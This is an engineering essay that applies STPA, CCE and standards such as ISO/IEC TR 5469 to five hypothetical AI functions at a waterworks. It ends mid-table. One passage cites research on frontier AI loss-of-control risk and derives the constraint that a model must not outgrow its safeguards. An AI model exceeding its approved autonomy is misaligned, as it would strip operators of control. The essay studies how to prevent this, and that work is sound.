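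If so, an AI product's reliability is a poor guide to where it belongs on the map. Asking who or what can command the harmful state is more useful. Only a few pieces of equipment can leave the town's water short of chlorine, and only a few people and programs can command them. Listing those people and programs will reveal any AI function among them, even if the vendor added it in a software update and nobody at the works thinks of it as AI.

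Operators can also start from the loss when deciding whether to buy an AI system. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends defining unacceptable consequences first, then deciding whether to use AI in a function at all, and only then deciding how far to go in securing it.

### The four steps of STPA

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, so dry taps can count as well as deaths. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists both the release of a toxic chemical and the inability to make the product as hazards. "The dosing pump fails" is not a hazard, because it names a component and would narrow the search too early. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than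 about seven to ten hazards.

The works settles on three losses: people fall ill, the town has no water, or a main pump is wrecked. Four hazards lead to them:

- **H1:** Water leaves the works with too little chlorine to kill germs at its current temperature.
- **H2:** Water leaves the works with too much chlorine to drink.
- **H3:** The reservoir holds less than the town will use before the pumps can refill it.
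- **H4:** A main pump keeps running with an overheating bearing.

The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "water must leave the works with enough chlorine for its temperature". The setpoint isn't part of H1, so A can violate the constraint even when the controller holds A's setpoint perfectly. A HAZOP team could reach the same result, but only if it defined the node's purpose well.

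The team draws the **control structure**, which shows every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Controllers can be people or software, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds teams and language-model agents. Leveson and Thomas stress that control doesn't require obedience. For example, air traffic control directs pilots, but they may refuse an instruction that would make the aircraft unsafe. So D's recommendation to restart the pumps counts as a command, even though the operator can ignore it.

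| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Works manager | Procedures and budgets for the staff | Monthly reports |
| Operator | Pump starts and stops, setpoints, overrides of the schedule | Screens, and alarms mostly through D |
| D, alarm assistant | Recommendations to the operator | The alarm stream, but not what the operator did next |
| B, with the scheduling software | Running times for the main pumps | Reservoir level; the town's demand, once a day |
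| A, chlorine optimiser | The chlorine setpoint | River temperature and chlorine readings |
| Maintenance planner, advised by C | Dates for overhauls and the trip tests that go with them | C's pump ratings, but not the date of the last trip test |
| E, security tool | Disconnection of a controller | Network traffic, but nothing about water or chlorine |
| Dosing and pump controllers | The dosing pump and the main pumps | Chlorine analyser, pump status |

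Much of the table's value is in the right-hand column. Even before anyone has analysed an accident, it shows that the planner schedules a safety test without receiving the date of the last one.

Teams may disagree about whether D's summary is a command or feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that such labeling mistakes rarely matter much, because if a team doesn't consider a missing message as a command in the third step, it will consider it as feedback in the fourth.

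**Unsafe control actions.** A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context and under the worst conditions, it leads to a hazard. There are four types:

1. The controller doesn't give the command when the system needs it.
2. The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The team has to write down the context each time, because leaving the pumps off in the morning is sensible on a cool day but dangerous on a hot one. The team must also describe the plant's actual state, not the state shown in the controller's data.

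**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks what could cause the unsafe action. The controller may break down, follow a flawed rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or work from an inaccurate picture of the process. Leveson and Thomas count rules that became inadequate as conditions changed among the flawed ones, which could include those a model learned from last year's river data. The team also looks for cases in which the controller gives the right command but it isn't carried out, for example because E has disconnected the pump controller.

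### What B and D can do wrong

The team works through all four types for the forecast and the assistant.

| Function and type | Unsafe control action | Scenario behind it |
|---|---|---|
| B, not given | The schedule leaves the pumps off while the town uses far more water than forecast (H3) | B forecasts once a day, in the afternoon, and gets no reading of the morning's demand |
| B, given | The schedule starts a main pump while the dosing pump is stopped (H1) | The scheduling software has no signal from the dosing pump |
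| B, too late | Pumping starts at 2 a.m. when the reservoir needs the whole night to fill (H3) | The office server restarts in the evening and the forecast file arrives hours late |
| B, stopped too soon | The pumps stop an hour before the reservoir has enough for the morning (H3) | The level sensor reads high |
| D, not given | D leaves out the low-level alarm while the reservoir is emptying (H3) | Operators dismissed a month of false low-level alarms, and D now ranks that alarm low |
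| D, given | D recommends restarting the main pumps while the dosing pump is stopped (H1) | One dosing alarm arrives among sixty and falls below D's cut-off |
| D, too late | D reports high chlorine after the water has left the works (H2) | D waits for a burst of alarms to end before it writes, and this burst lasts twenty minutes |
| D, stopped too soon | D drops an alarm while the problem continues (any hazard) | The operator has acknowledged the alarm, and D treats it as resolved |

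The second row shows that B's schedule can send undisinfected water up the hill. The hazard review didn't show this, listing B only as a cause of an empty reservoir and occasionally of too much chlorine. A demand forecast is not an obvious place to look for a disinfection failure.

D's bad recommendation also leads to a main pump running without chlorine, as does the case in which E cuts off the dosing controller and the chlorine tank runs empty. The works can deal with all three cases by fitting a relay that stops a main pump if chlorine isn't flowing within a minute of the pump starting. Reviewers who took the three products one at a time would probably have written a separate requirement for each vendor.

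The relay creates a new way to interrupt service. If it stops the pumps at ten on the hot morning, the town has eighty minutes of water left. This risk is a good example of why to repeat the STPA process whenever the team adds a controller, as Hong and colleagues describe.

The team analyses people's actions in the same way. One unsafe action for the operator is "doesn't override the schedule while the reservoir is emptying". D may have left out the alarm, or the procedures may not have specified when the night shift should override. One for the planner is "postpones an overhaul when the trip test is already due". The scenario behind it is a gap in the control structure, because the planner never sees the test date. The analysis therefore leads the team to C's effect on the safety system without their having to guess that maintenance software might have one.

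### CCE and the smaller dosing pump

CCE assumes that a determined attacker will eventually get into the network, and concentrates on what the attacker could do to the plant from there. It has four phases:

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** Managers and engineers score possible events by measures such as the number of people affected, the danger to life, the duration and the cost of recovery. They keep only the few events the organisation can't accept.
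2. **System-of-systems analysis.** For each event, the team records what it depends on, including equipment, software, suppliers, staff and documents.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team looks at that record as an attacker would, and works out in general terms what someone would have to know and control to cause the event.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** Engineers break the chain, preferably by making the event physically impossible. Where they can't, they plan how to detect it and recover.

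The last phase draws on a broader practice called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers account for digital failure when they choose pumps, valves and tanks, so that the plant's safety doesn't depend entirely on the people who secure its network. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for the practice in 2022.

At the water works, the team keeps three events on its list of losses that must not happen: the town receives water overdosed with treatment chemicals, receives undisinfected water, or runs out of water. It removes a wrecked pump from the list because the pump, though expensive, can be replaced.

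A smaller dosing pump can physically prevent a chlorine overdose. At full flow the works treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so adding one milligram per litre takes one kilogram of chlorine an hour. If the present dosing pump can deliver 10 kilograms an hour, software that ran it at maximum output would add 10 milligrams to every litre, and only the alarm and the trip could prevent an overdose. A pump limited to 2.5 kilograms an hour would add at most 2.5 milligrams per litre at that flow, which is below the trip's threshold of 3. This limit applies whether the bad command comes from A, a tired operator or an intruder.

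It holds only at full flow, though. With one main pump running, the same 2.5 kilograms go into half as much water and the concentration reaches 5. So the works needs a separate small dosing pump for each main pump, each limited to 1.25 kilograms an hour and wired to run only when its main pump does.

A pump can also be too small. Dirt in the river uses up part of the chlorine before it can kill germs. If a storm raises that loss to 1.5 milligrams per litre, the works must add 2.5 to keep its usual 1.0, which is the most the small pumps can deliver. If the river gets dirtier than that, the works will need bigger pumps, which could raise the chlorine above 3 milligrams per litre when the water is clean. Engineers therefore need a record of the river's worst days before they order pumps.

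The works can protect the town from dry taps with a float switch in the reservoir. When the volume falls to 1,000 cubic metres, the switch starts the main pumps over its own cable, regardless of the schedule. On the hot morning, the two pumps refill the reservoir without relying on B, D, the operator or the network. If C's advice has left the works with a single pump, the reservoir still loses 250 cubic metres an hour, and the taps run dry at 14.00 instead of 11.20.

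The two devices can conflict. If the chlorine tank is empty and the reservoir is low, the float switch signals the pumps to start, but the chlorine relay keeps them off. Somebody has to decide in advance whether undisinfected water is better than none, and it should be the works manager rather than whoever wires the relay.

### How much tracing this saves

Suppose the company that owns the works uses forty AI functions, including several for billing and recruitment. A team that starts from products has to trace all forty, while one that starts from the three events follows the commands upstream from the main pumps and the dosing pumps and doesn't have to examine most of the office software. MITRE describes a similar narrowing in a 2013 US executive order, which identified the infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. MITRE proposes doing the same for AI, starting with the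 sectors that depend on it and narrowing to the functions that could cause severe harm.

The team can also stop tracing when it reaches a physical limit. Once the small dosing pumps are in, the team doesn't need to know which software can raise the chlorine setpoint, including software the works hasn't bought yet. This saves more work than skipping the billing system, because tracing everything that can change a setpoint is slow and the list keeps changing. Underdosing has no equivalent limit, so the team still needs to trace A for H1.

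The savings come with a risk of missing some decisions. When the works removed the wrecked pump from its list, it also removed C's delay of the trip test. C would come back only through its effect on the number of pumps available on a hot morning. STPA kept C because a wrecked pump was one of its losses, but a team using STPA would also have missed C if it had drawn the system's boundary around the control room.

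A team can also stop tracing backwards too soon, for instance at the scheduling software, which is not AI and has worked for years. The team finds B only if it keeps asking where each number comes from.

A control structure also leaves out how close components are to each other, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, so it won't show that a fire in a pump motor could destroy the dosing controller in the next cabinet.

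The drawing of the control structure can also go out of date without any change to the wiring. HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems* describes a hypothetical maritime operations centre where analysts gradually organise their work around a model's risk ranking, until they put the ranking ahead of their own judgement. If the night staff come to rely on D in the same way, the drawing will still show them reading the full alarm list.

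### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They support this very strong claim with a footnote that refers readers to a website of workshop presentations.

Two independent comparisons don't support it. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with FMEA and compared the result with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards and eight did not. Between nine and eleven hazards appeared only in the STPA, depending on whether one uses the paper's diagram or its hazard-by-hazard list. Both methods found many software hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes,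 especially for communication errors, but neither method found any human-error hazards. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, which also makes it a poor test for something like D.

In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) compared STPA with HAZOP on driverless carriers that share port roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP. The teams found mostly similar scenarios in a similar amount of time, though the paper doesn't give hours. They had exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more similar. One clear difference, according to Heikkilä and colleagues, was that STPA helps find flaws in the design itself, whereas HAZOP doesn't because it assumes the intended design is safe. STPA also covers whether a command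 was carried out. However, it produced a lot of text, which sometimes got in the way of group work, and a control structure whose completeness was hard to check.

The most favourable evidence comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration project in which about twenty of the agency's specialists worked with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. The participants applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process, and learned only afterwards which faults had shown up in operation. They found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the standard process had missed.

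That is a good design, because the participants couldn't steer towards a known answer. But the main report gives no count of flaws found and missed, and its findings come largely from surveys of the participants. A second team will often find something new whatever method it uses, and nobody gave a comparable team the same time with the older methods. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA manual.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, another method for software-heavy systems. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) set out to compare STPA with fault trees and FMEA because, it says, there was "no clear understanding" of how STPA's capabilities and difficulties compared with those of the other two.

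The evidence supports operators using STPA where HAZOP is weakest, on functions that can cause harm while working as designed. It doesn't justify discarding a good HAZOP, because the eight extra hazards found with FMEA suggest that the older methods catch things STPA misses.

### STPA on learned systems and agents

In recent years, researchers have begun applying STPA to AI itself. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the risk that people lose control of them. The work is still useful to a waterworks because the method stays the same when the controller is an AI agent.

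*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that would suit D. Safeguards must match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times, and if the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Suppose D's vendor releases a version that can restart pumps itself. The works approved D on the basis that an operator would read its summary and decide what to do with the pumps, so under this constraint the new feature stays off until the works has reviewed it.

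Learned controllers are harder to analyse than ordinary ones. *RL-STPA* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It argues that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. When the dosing controller does something odd, an engineer can find the flawed rule by reading its program, but if A is a neural network, it has no such rule to read. The team can still state the unsafe action ("sets 0.6 when the water is at 4 °C"), but someone has to run A on cold-water data to find out whether A would do it.

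### Objections

**One objection is that STPA takes too much work.** Hong and colleagues, who favour STPA, call it labour-intensive and say that it needs experts and is used mainly in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake. They propose using language models to help with the analysis. But the port study found that STPA took about as long as HAZOP. The works' control structure has about a dozen commands, and checking each for four types of unsafe control action makes around fifty questions. Many have obvious answers, so the analysis would probably take days. A large refinery would take longer, though Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract structure and adding detail only where it is needed.

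The method also applies beyond aircraft. In *A System-Theoretic, Control-Inspired View and Approach to Process Safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue for using it in process plants, where they see little progress in reducing accidents. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) applies STPA to an automated water-quality system, and *A Systems Approach to Identifying Hazards in the Management of Stream Buffers* applies it to the land along streams that supply drinking water.

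**The result depends on who does the analysis.** Small operators should worry about this objection most. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, which usually takes years of experience on large projects, and that success is limited without one. Few waterworks employ such a person. HAZOP results also vary between teams reviewing the same process, but the problem is milder because far more people know how to lead a HAZOP.

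STPA's fixed sentence structure lets a reviewer see at once when an unsafe action lacks a context or doesn't lead to any hazard. The last step, where analysts devise scenarios, has been the weak point. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios too, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. This structure can't help with a controller that analysts left out of the control structure diagram.

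**STPA gives no probabilities.** It is a worst-case method, so the team has to list an unsafe action even if three safeguards protect against it. A manager with money for one repair gets a long list and no frequencies. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random the way a bearing does, so failure rates for software and people mean little. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

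The reply is a good reason to distrust an invented failure rate for A, but it doesn't help the manager choose. The manager can start by ranking the unsafe actions by the loss they lead to, which puts undisinfected water above a wrecked motor. After that, LOPA is still useful for the parts that have credible failure rates, such as the trip and the relay. The physical limits are the easiest case, since nobody needs to estimate the probability of an overdose that the pumps can't deliver.

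**CCE can also be used for accidents, which account for most AI failures.** Although CCE is about attackers, only its targeting phase assumes one. A dry reservoir harms the town equally whether an intruder or a heatwave spoiled the forecast, and the float switch works in both cases. For accidents, the team can replace "what would an attacker need to control?" with "what would have to be wrong at the same time?" Analysts can extend STPA from accidents to security just as easily, by also asking whether an adversary could introduce each flaw.

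The substitution isn't perfect. An attacker can choose the hottest morning and disable the alarm first, so planning for an attacker covers many unlucky coincidences. But attackers look for large effects, and a team that thinks like an attacker may overlook a trip test delayed three months because a planner had a full calendar. An operator who has time for only one of the two methods, and who worries more about ordinary mistakes than sabotage, should choose STPA and favor physical limits, as CCE does.

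### The verdict on the five functions

As in the hazard review, all five functions can cause serious trouble. B now ranks higher because its schedule can send out undisinfected water as well as empty the reservoir. C's rank depends on whether the works counts a wrecked pump as a loss.

| Function | Hazards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, chlorine optimiser | H1, H2 | Can change the process. Small dosing pumps remove the overdose. Underdosing remains, so the dosing controller should enforce a minimum that rises in cold water, using a second thermometer |
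| B, demand forecast | H1, H3 | Can interrupt service and change the process. The float switch and the chlorine relay cover its worst errors |
| C, pump failure prediction | H4, and H3 if it leaves too few pumps | Can weaken a safety system. STPA finds this through the planner's missing test date; CCE misses it once the wrecked pump is off the list |
| D, alarm assistant | H1 to H4, through the operator | Can change the process and interrupt service. The relay blocks its worst recommendation, but other missing or late alarms still need a separate display |
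| E, security tool | H1, H3 | Can interrupt service and leave the dosing pump without chlorine. The relay turns undisinfected water into a stopped supply, so E should need a person's approval to disconnect a dosing or pump controller |

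## Deciding in advance which kinds of AI may do which jobs

A small waterworks may have neither an STPA facilitator nor a free week for a HAZOP, but it can still follow a rule such as "no language model may start a pump." The manager of any waterworks can check a vendor's new product against that rule in a few minutes.

People who favour fixed rules object that case-by-case review is slow and that its results vary from team to team. A team may also meet only after the company has bought the product, when a recommendation against using it would be unwelcome. With a rule, experts do the hard analysis once for a whole industry, and each operator reviews only what the rule leaves open.

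### The suppliers' bright line

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* sets out such a rule. Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, did the research. He had help from a group that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, which make industrial control systems. ISA hosted the work and published it in April 2025, but it is not an official ISA position.

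The suppliers want a limit on which kinds of AI may do which jobs, partly because regulation doesn't reach every plant. Regulators' rules typically bind the companies that run infrastructure, not those that sell them equipment, and most of the 16 US infrastructure sectors have no such regulator. The same suppliers sell to all 16 sectors, so a limit built into their products would also protect plants in sectors without a regulator. The briefing adds that companies hesitate to invest while regulators give them no guidance.

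The rule separates generative AI, such as language models, from other machine learning, and then looks at how critical the controlled system is.

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: a failure could cause a nuclear accident or a cascading blackout | May guide the operator, who decides | May act instead of the operator, even in advanced safety instrumented systems |
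| Middle: moderate consequences | May suggest specific actions; the operator decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

Roxey and the suppliers use the term "command broker" for the person who decides. They place the bright line between the top two rows, but generative AI also needs a broker in the middle row, so in practice the limit for generative AI is one row lower. They also want red-teaming (attack-style testing) for both kinds of AI in the top two rows.

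A second rule sorts functions by what the regulator protects. On the grid, that is reliability, so regulators should restrict AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand, and assess AI used in generation, transmission or distribution. At a nuclear plant, they should restrict AI in the systems most important to safety and assess it in the next most important ones. At the invented works, regulators following the same rule would presumably restrict AI that affects disinfection.

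The two rules are hard to reconcile, because the second would restrict AI in the most critical systems while the table lets machine learning run them. The Japanese guidelines and Koelemij are both stricter about AI in safety systems. People who agree on having a fixed line therefore disagree about whether machine learning belongs in a safety system, which is probably the most important question in drawing one.

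### A reactor adviser and an overloaded feeder

The briefing applies its dividing line to two hypothetical cases. The first begins with real history from the 1990s, when America's 104 reactors used printed circuit boards for some safety controls. The boards read temperatures, pressures and flows, adjusted the feedwater and could shut down a reactor without an operator. Engineers could test the boards' logic rigorously.

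By the early 2010s, plants had replaced the boards with small industrial computers. Some engineers consider 20,000 lines of code the limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software does only what it should, and the computers' software was well over that. Plants got the regulator's approval by offering performance tests instead of formal proofs.

According to the briefing, machine learning in these systems can still shut down a reactor or adjust the feedwater in today's plants. Vendors also collect data from many plants, and a generative model trained on that data could answer engineers' questions. The briefing describes a hypothetical model that helps the shift technical advisor, a senior reactor operator who supports the control room crew. The model would use the plant's safety measurements to work out a safe operating range. Under the bright line, it may give advice but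 may not act automatically, because Roxey and the suppliers consider generative AI too "non-deterministic".

The history doesn't support that reason very well. The computers of the 2010s ran ordinary programs, which normally give the same output for the same input. The plants gave up the ability to prove what the software would do, and the regulator accepted tests instead.

The second case is about Jim, who manages small power sources and flexible loads for an electricity distributor. A support vector machine, an older kind of machine learning, forecasts the next day's conditions. Jim's AI assistant uses the forecast to recommend how much power an electric car charging station may draw, and Jim sets the limit accordingly. The chargers overload the feeder, the line that supplies the area. The feeder disconnects, and the area loses power.

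The failure seems inexplicable until Jim checks an activity log and remembers the assistant's advice. He cuts the station's load by hand while a colleague reconfigures the network to restore the feeder. The investigators conclude that the forecast was wrong and that a system outside the grid's main control system had been making decisions that could affect the grid. Automated checks against live data from the control system would have warned Jim sooner.

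The bright line permits everything in this story. The forecast came from machine learning, which is on the accepted side of the line, and a trained support vector machine is among the most deterministic kinds of AI. Jim was the command broker. The power went out without a closed loop, but the briefing points out that the assistant could also have run in one, which would have put the event in the highest category.

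B's low forecast for the hot morning is almost the same failure. The remedy in both cases is to compare the forecast with live measurements, whichever kind of AI produced it.

### What the security agencies advise on language models

CISA and its partners set a narrower limit in their December 2025 guidance, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing an overdose, not cybersecurity.

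Their first reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in an industrial plant. Their second is that it can hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They warn that false information could lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment or a production halt. Elsewhere they mention that engineers usually build randomness into language models, but they don't use this to argue against using the models for safety decisions. That makes their advice easier to defend than the bright line, because a model can still give false answers with the randomness switched off.

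The same reasons apply to tools that the advice does not restrict. The agencies worry that an operator will act on wrong information that an AI has hallucinated. D complies with the advice because it makes no safety decisions, but it can still mislead the night operator in this way.

For AI in general, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. A is closed-loop, so it should be limited under the agencies' advice, but it is acceptable under the suppliers' table.

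Operators who turn such advice into company policy should define "AI" carefully. The guidance counts some software without machine learning as AI, such as ladder logic (the conventional way of programming industrial controllers) and some safety instrumented systems. A plant that adopted this definition and then banned AI from safety functions might have to remove existing protections such as its chlorine trip.

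### A grid of uses and technologies

The most systematic scheme comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on using AI in and around safety functions. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, gives an example classification based on how close the AI is to a safety function and how far engineers can verify the technology.

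The first axis has six usage levels. Their letters have nothing to do with the five functions at the works.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example for the works' chlorine trip |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A neural network decides when to shut off the chlorine |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks whether the trip's analyser is healthy |
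| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | AI helps to write the shut-off logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | AI helps to write the analyser's health check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The chlorine optimiser changes how often the trip has to act |
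| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A billing chatbot on another network |

The second axis has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that make it adequately safe. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when ISO and IEC published the report. One product can span several classes. The software libraries that a neural network uses may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

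The usage level and the technology class together determine what is required. At usage level D, existing standards are enough whatever the technology. At every other level, Class I follows existing standards, Class II needs the extra methods, and Class III has no known route to an acceptable risk. At levels A1 to C, the model must also do all its learning during development, which rules out an optimiser that keeps learning while it runs the plant.

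Usage level C is the most useful part of the scheme for the works because it covers tool C, the maintenance tool, which never acts on the trip but can postpone its test. The suppliers' table leaves out that kind of influence because it covers only the system being controlled.

But an operator can't tell usage level C from usage level D by reading a product description. Somebody has to trace the routes by which the AI could affect a safety function and establish that there are none, so the map has to come before the classification. The classification also covers only functional safety, so a forecast that leads to an empty reservoir without endangering anyone could count as harmless.

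TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI in safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used to design safety functions. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains worked examples, reached the committee draft stage, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Vendors cannot offer a valid certificate of compliance with the series until it is published.

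### How nuclear regulators grade systems

Nuclear regulators have long sorted equipment by its importance to safety. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) describes three grades used in the United States. The highest grade is safety-related systems, which the plant relies on during and after the accidents its designers planned for. The next is systems that are important to safety, and the lowest is nonsafety systems. Analysts can refine the grades with risk measures such as the expected frequency of core damage.

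The requirements for an AI function then depend on what it does and on the grade of the equipment it affects. Muhlheim and colleagues found that nuclear plants were using AI only for nonsafety work in 2023.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not added a general ban on any kind of AI. Its October 2024 review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded that the framework was "generally sufficient", with some areas that might need clarification. The NRC still gave that as its position in November 2026. (It now calls the technology "super intelligence", as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains, because of an executive order in September.)

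A gap analysis by the Southwest Research Institute, summarised in Nuclear Engineering International, found 71 guides that might not fit AI. Many are written as if a person will carry out a test or take an action, though most of the underlying regulations require only that it gets done. The analysis also found that the regulations do restrict the type of model in two areas, emergency core cooling and metal fractures, where they require models based on physics and so rule out purely learned ones. Fixed rules about which technology may be used can therefore work in a demanding industry, at least when they cover a narrow calculation that experts understand well.

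For AI in general, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have preferred to grade by consequence. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that their joint paper of September 2024 discusses managing AI according to what happens if it fails and how autonomous it is. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). It also lists dynamic retraining on new information as a possible benefit of AI, as World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports. TR 5469 excludes this kind of learning wherever it could affect a safety function.

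Since then, regulators have been working through examples. In May 2026, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation finished a seven-month project in which regulators and companies explored how to show that computer vision and data classification systems are safe (ONR, 2026). Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which experts built a mock safety case for AI that monitors a reactor in real time.

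To use this approach, a waterworks would first have to draw up a list grading its equipment by importance to safety. A nuclear plant already has such a list, so its staff can look up the grade of whatever an AI function affects. A component's safety role also matters under the EU's AI Act, though the Act has its own legal test.

### Does determinism mark the right line?

Roxey and the suppliers put machine learning on one side of their line because it "can be deterministic", and generative AI on the other because it isn't. The word covers three properties that an operator needs to keep apart:

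- Software is **repeatable** if the same input always gives the same output.
- It is **predictable** if an engineer can tell beforehand what it will do with a new input.
- It is **verifiable** if someone can show, by proof or by enough testing, that it will stay within stated limits.

A language model can be repeatable. It writes one word fragment at a time, and its operator can usually set it to choose the most likely fragment every time. Suppose D's vendor does this and keeps the software and hardware fixed. D then leaves out the stopped dosing pump every time anyone replays the night of the sixty alarms. Engineers can reproduce the fault, which helps them investigate it, but the town still gets undisinfected water.

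The replays also provide little information about the next power dip. Sixty different alarms can arrive in about 8 × 10⁸¹ different orders, and a different order might produce a different summary. TR 5469 notes that AI models are often deterministic, but their output in a complex environment can appear random because nobody can check how they will respond to every possible situation.

Machine learning has the same problem. A model might always give the same output for the same input and still add too little chemical to cold water. TR 5469 lists seasonal change among the causes of such errors.

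If A also keeps learning, it doesn't even stay repeatable for long. A plant that tests it in June will be running a different version by January. The briefing mentions that machine learning can adjust itself during use, but still treats it as deterministic and accepts it in the most critical systems. ISO and IEC take the opposite view of continuous learning, because the software gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Their position is more convincing, since a test result is of little use once the software has changed.

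Randomness can be harmless. A program that picks a chlorine setpoint at random between 0.9 and 1.1 fails the test of determinism, but an engineer can quickly verify that it will never pick a setpoint of 3.

| Software | Repeatable? | Predictable on new inputs? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short conventional control program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D with its randomness switched off | Yes | No | Not for missing alarms |
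| A with its learning frozen | Yes | Partly | Its range, yes; whether the dose suits the water, only by extensive testing |
| A while it keeps learning | Until the next update | Partly | Only until the next update, unless a separate device enforces the limit |
| A random setpoint between 0.9 and 1.1 | No | Only the range | Yes, for the range |

### The best reply

Roxey and the suppliers could accept all this and still keep their line as a rule of thumb. Machine learning in a plant often turns a few measurements into one number. If A uses only the current river temperature and chlorine reading, and each can take about 200 values, there are about 40,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all. The dosing controller can also reject any number outside a fixed range. D accepts almost any text and writes a paragraph, and a range check can't detect that the paragraph leaves out the dosing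 pump.

The two possible mistakes are also not equally harmful. The plant loses some convenience if it wrongly forbids a language model to start pumps, but people may fall ill if it wrongly allows it. A crude rule that a busy manager will apply might prevent more harm than a subtle one that needs an expert.

This is a good reason to keep language models away from direct control at a works that can't assess them, but a much weaker reason to trust other kinds of AI. If A also uses the previous eleven readings from each sensor, the 40,000 combinations become roughly 10⁵⁵. A neural network that reads camera images isn't generative, but its inputs are at least as hard to cover with tests as D's. Conversely, a language model's output is very easy to check if the model can only choose between three approved pump schedules. Some products also combine generative AI with other kinds. The briefing's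 own example of good practice is a General Electric system in which machine learning probably monitors the turbines and generative AI communicates with the operator.

A better rule for operators might be that **software nobody has verified may act on critical equipment only through a limit that somebody has verified**. It applies equally to language models, optimisers and future products. The briefing describes a precedent from when control software became too complex to prove correct. Engineers enclosed some extremely high-impact systems in a simple logic device that they could test completely, and this device kept the complex controller within bounds. TR 5469 describes a similar supervision function for AI.

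The limit still has to be the right one, and A's fixed range is wrong in January. TR 5469 suggests basing the tests for such a limit on the hazards. The test data should include every dangerous situation the hazard analysis identified, with enough reasonable and diverse variations of each, and the model's output shouldn't change sharply when the input barely changes. For A, the situations to test are cold water, cold and dirty water, and cold water with a stuck thermometer.

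A limit on commands also does not deal with a missing alarm or a postponed test, so the works would need separate rules for those, such as "no AI may be the only display of a safety alarm" and "no AI may move the date of a safety test". Both rules are short and need no expertise to apply. But they come from the hazard reviews, and nobody would have thought of the second by asking whether C was generative. Fixed rules work best for passing on the findings of a careful analysis, particularly to operators who will never do one themselves.

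### The verdict on the five functions

Applied literally, the suppliers' table allows all five functions to continue unchanged, subject to testing. This assumes that E uses ordinary machine learning, as A, B and C do. The table would rule out only a future version of D that restarted pumps itself. Under TR 5469, all five can affect a safety function, so none should keep learning while in service.

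| Function | Suppliers' bright line | TR 5469 usage level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
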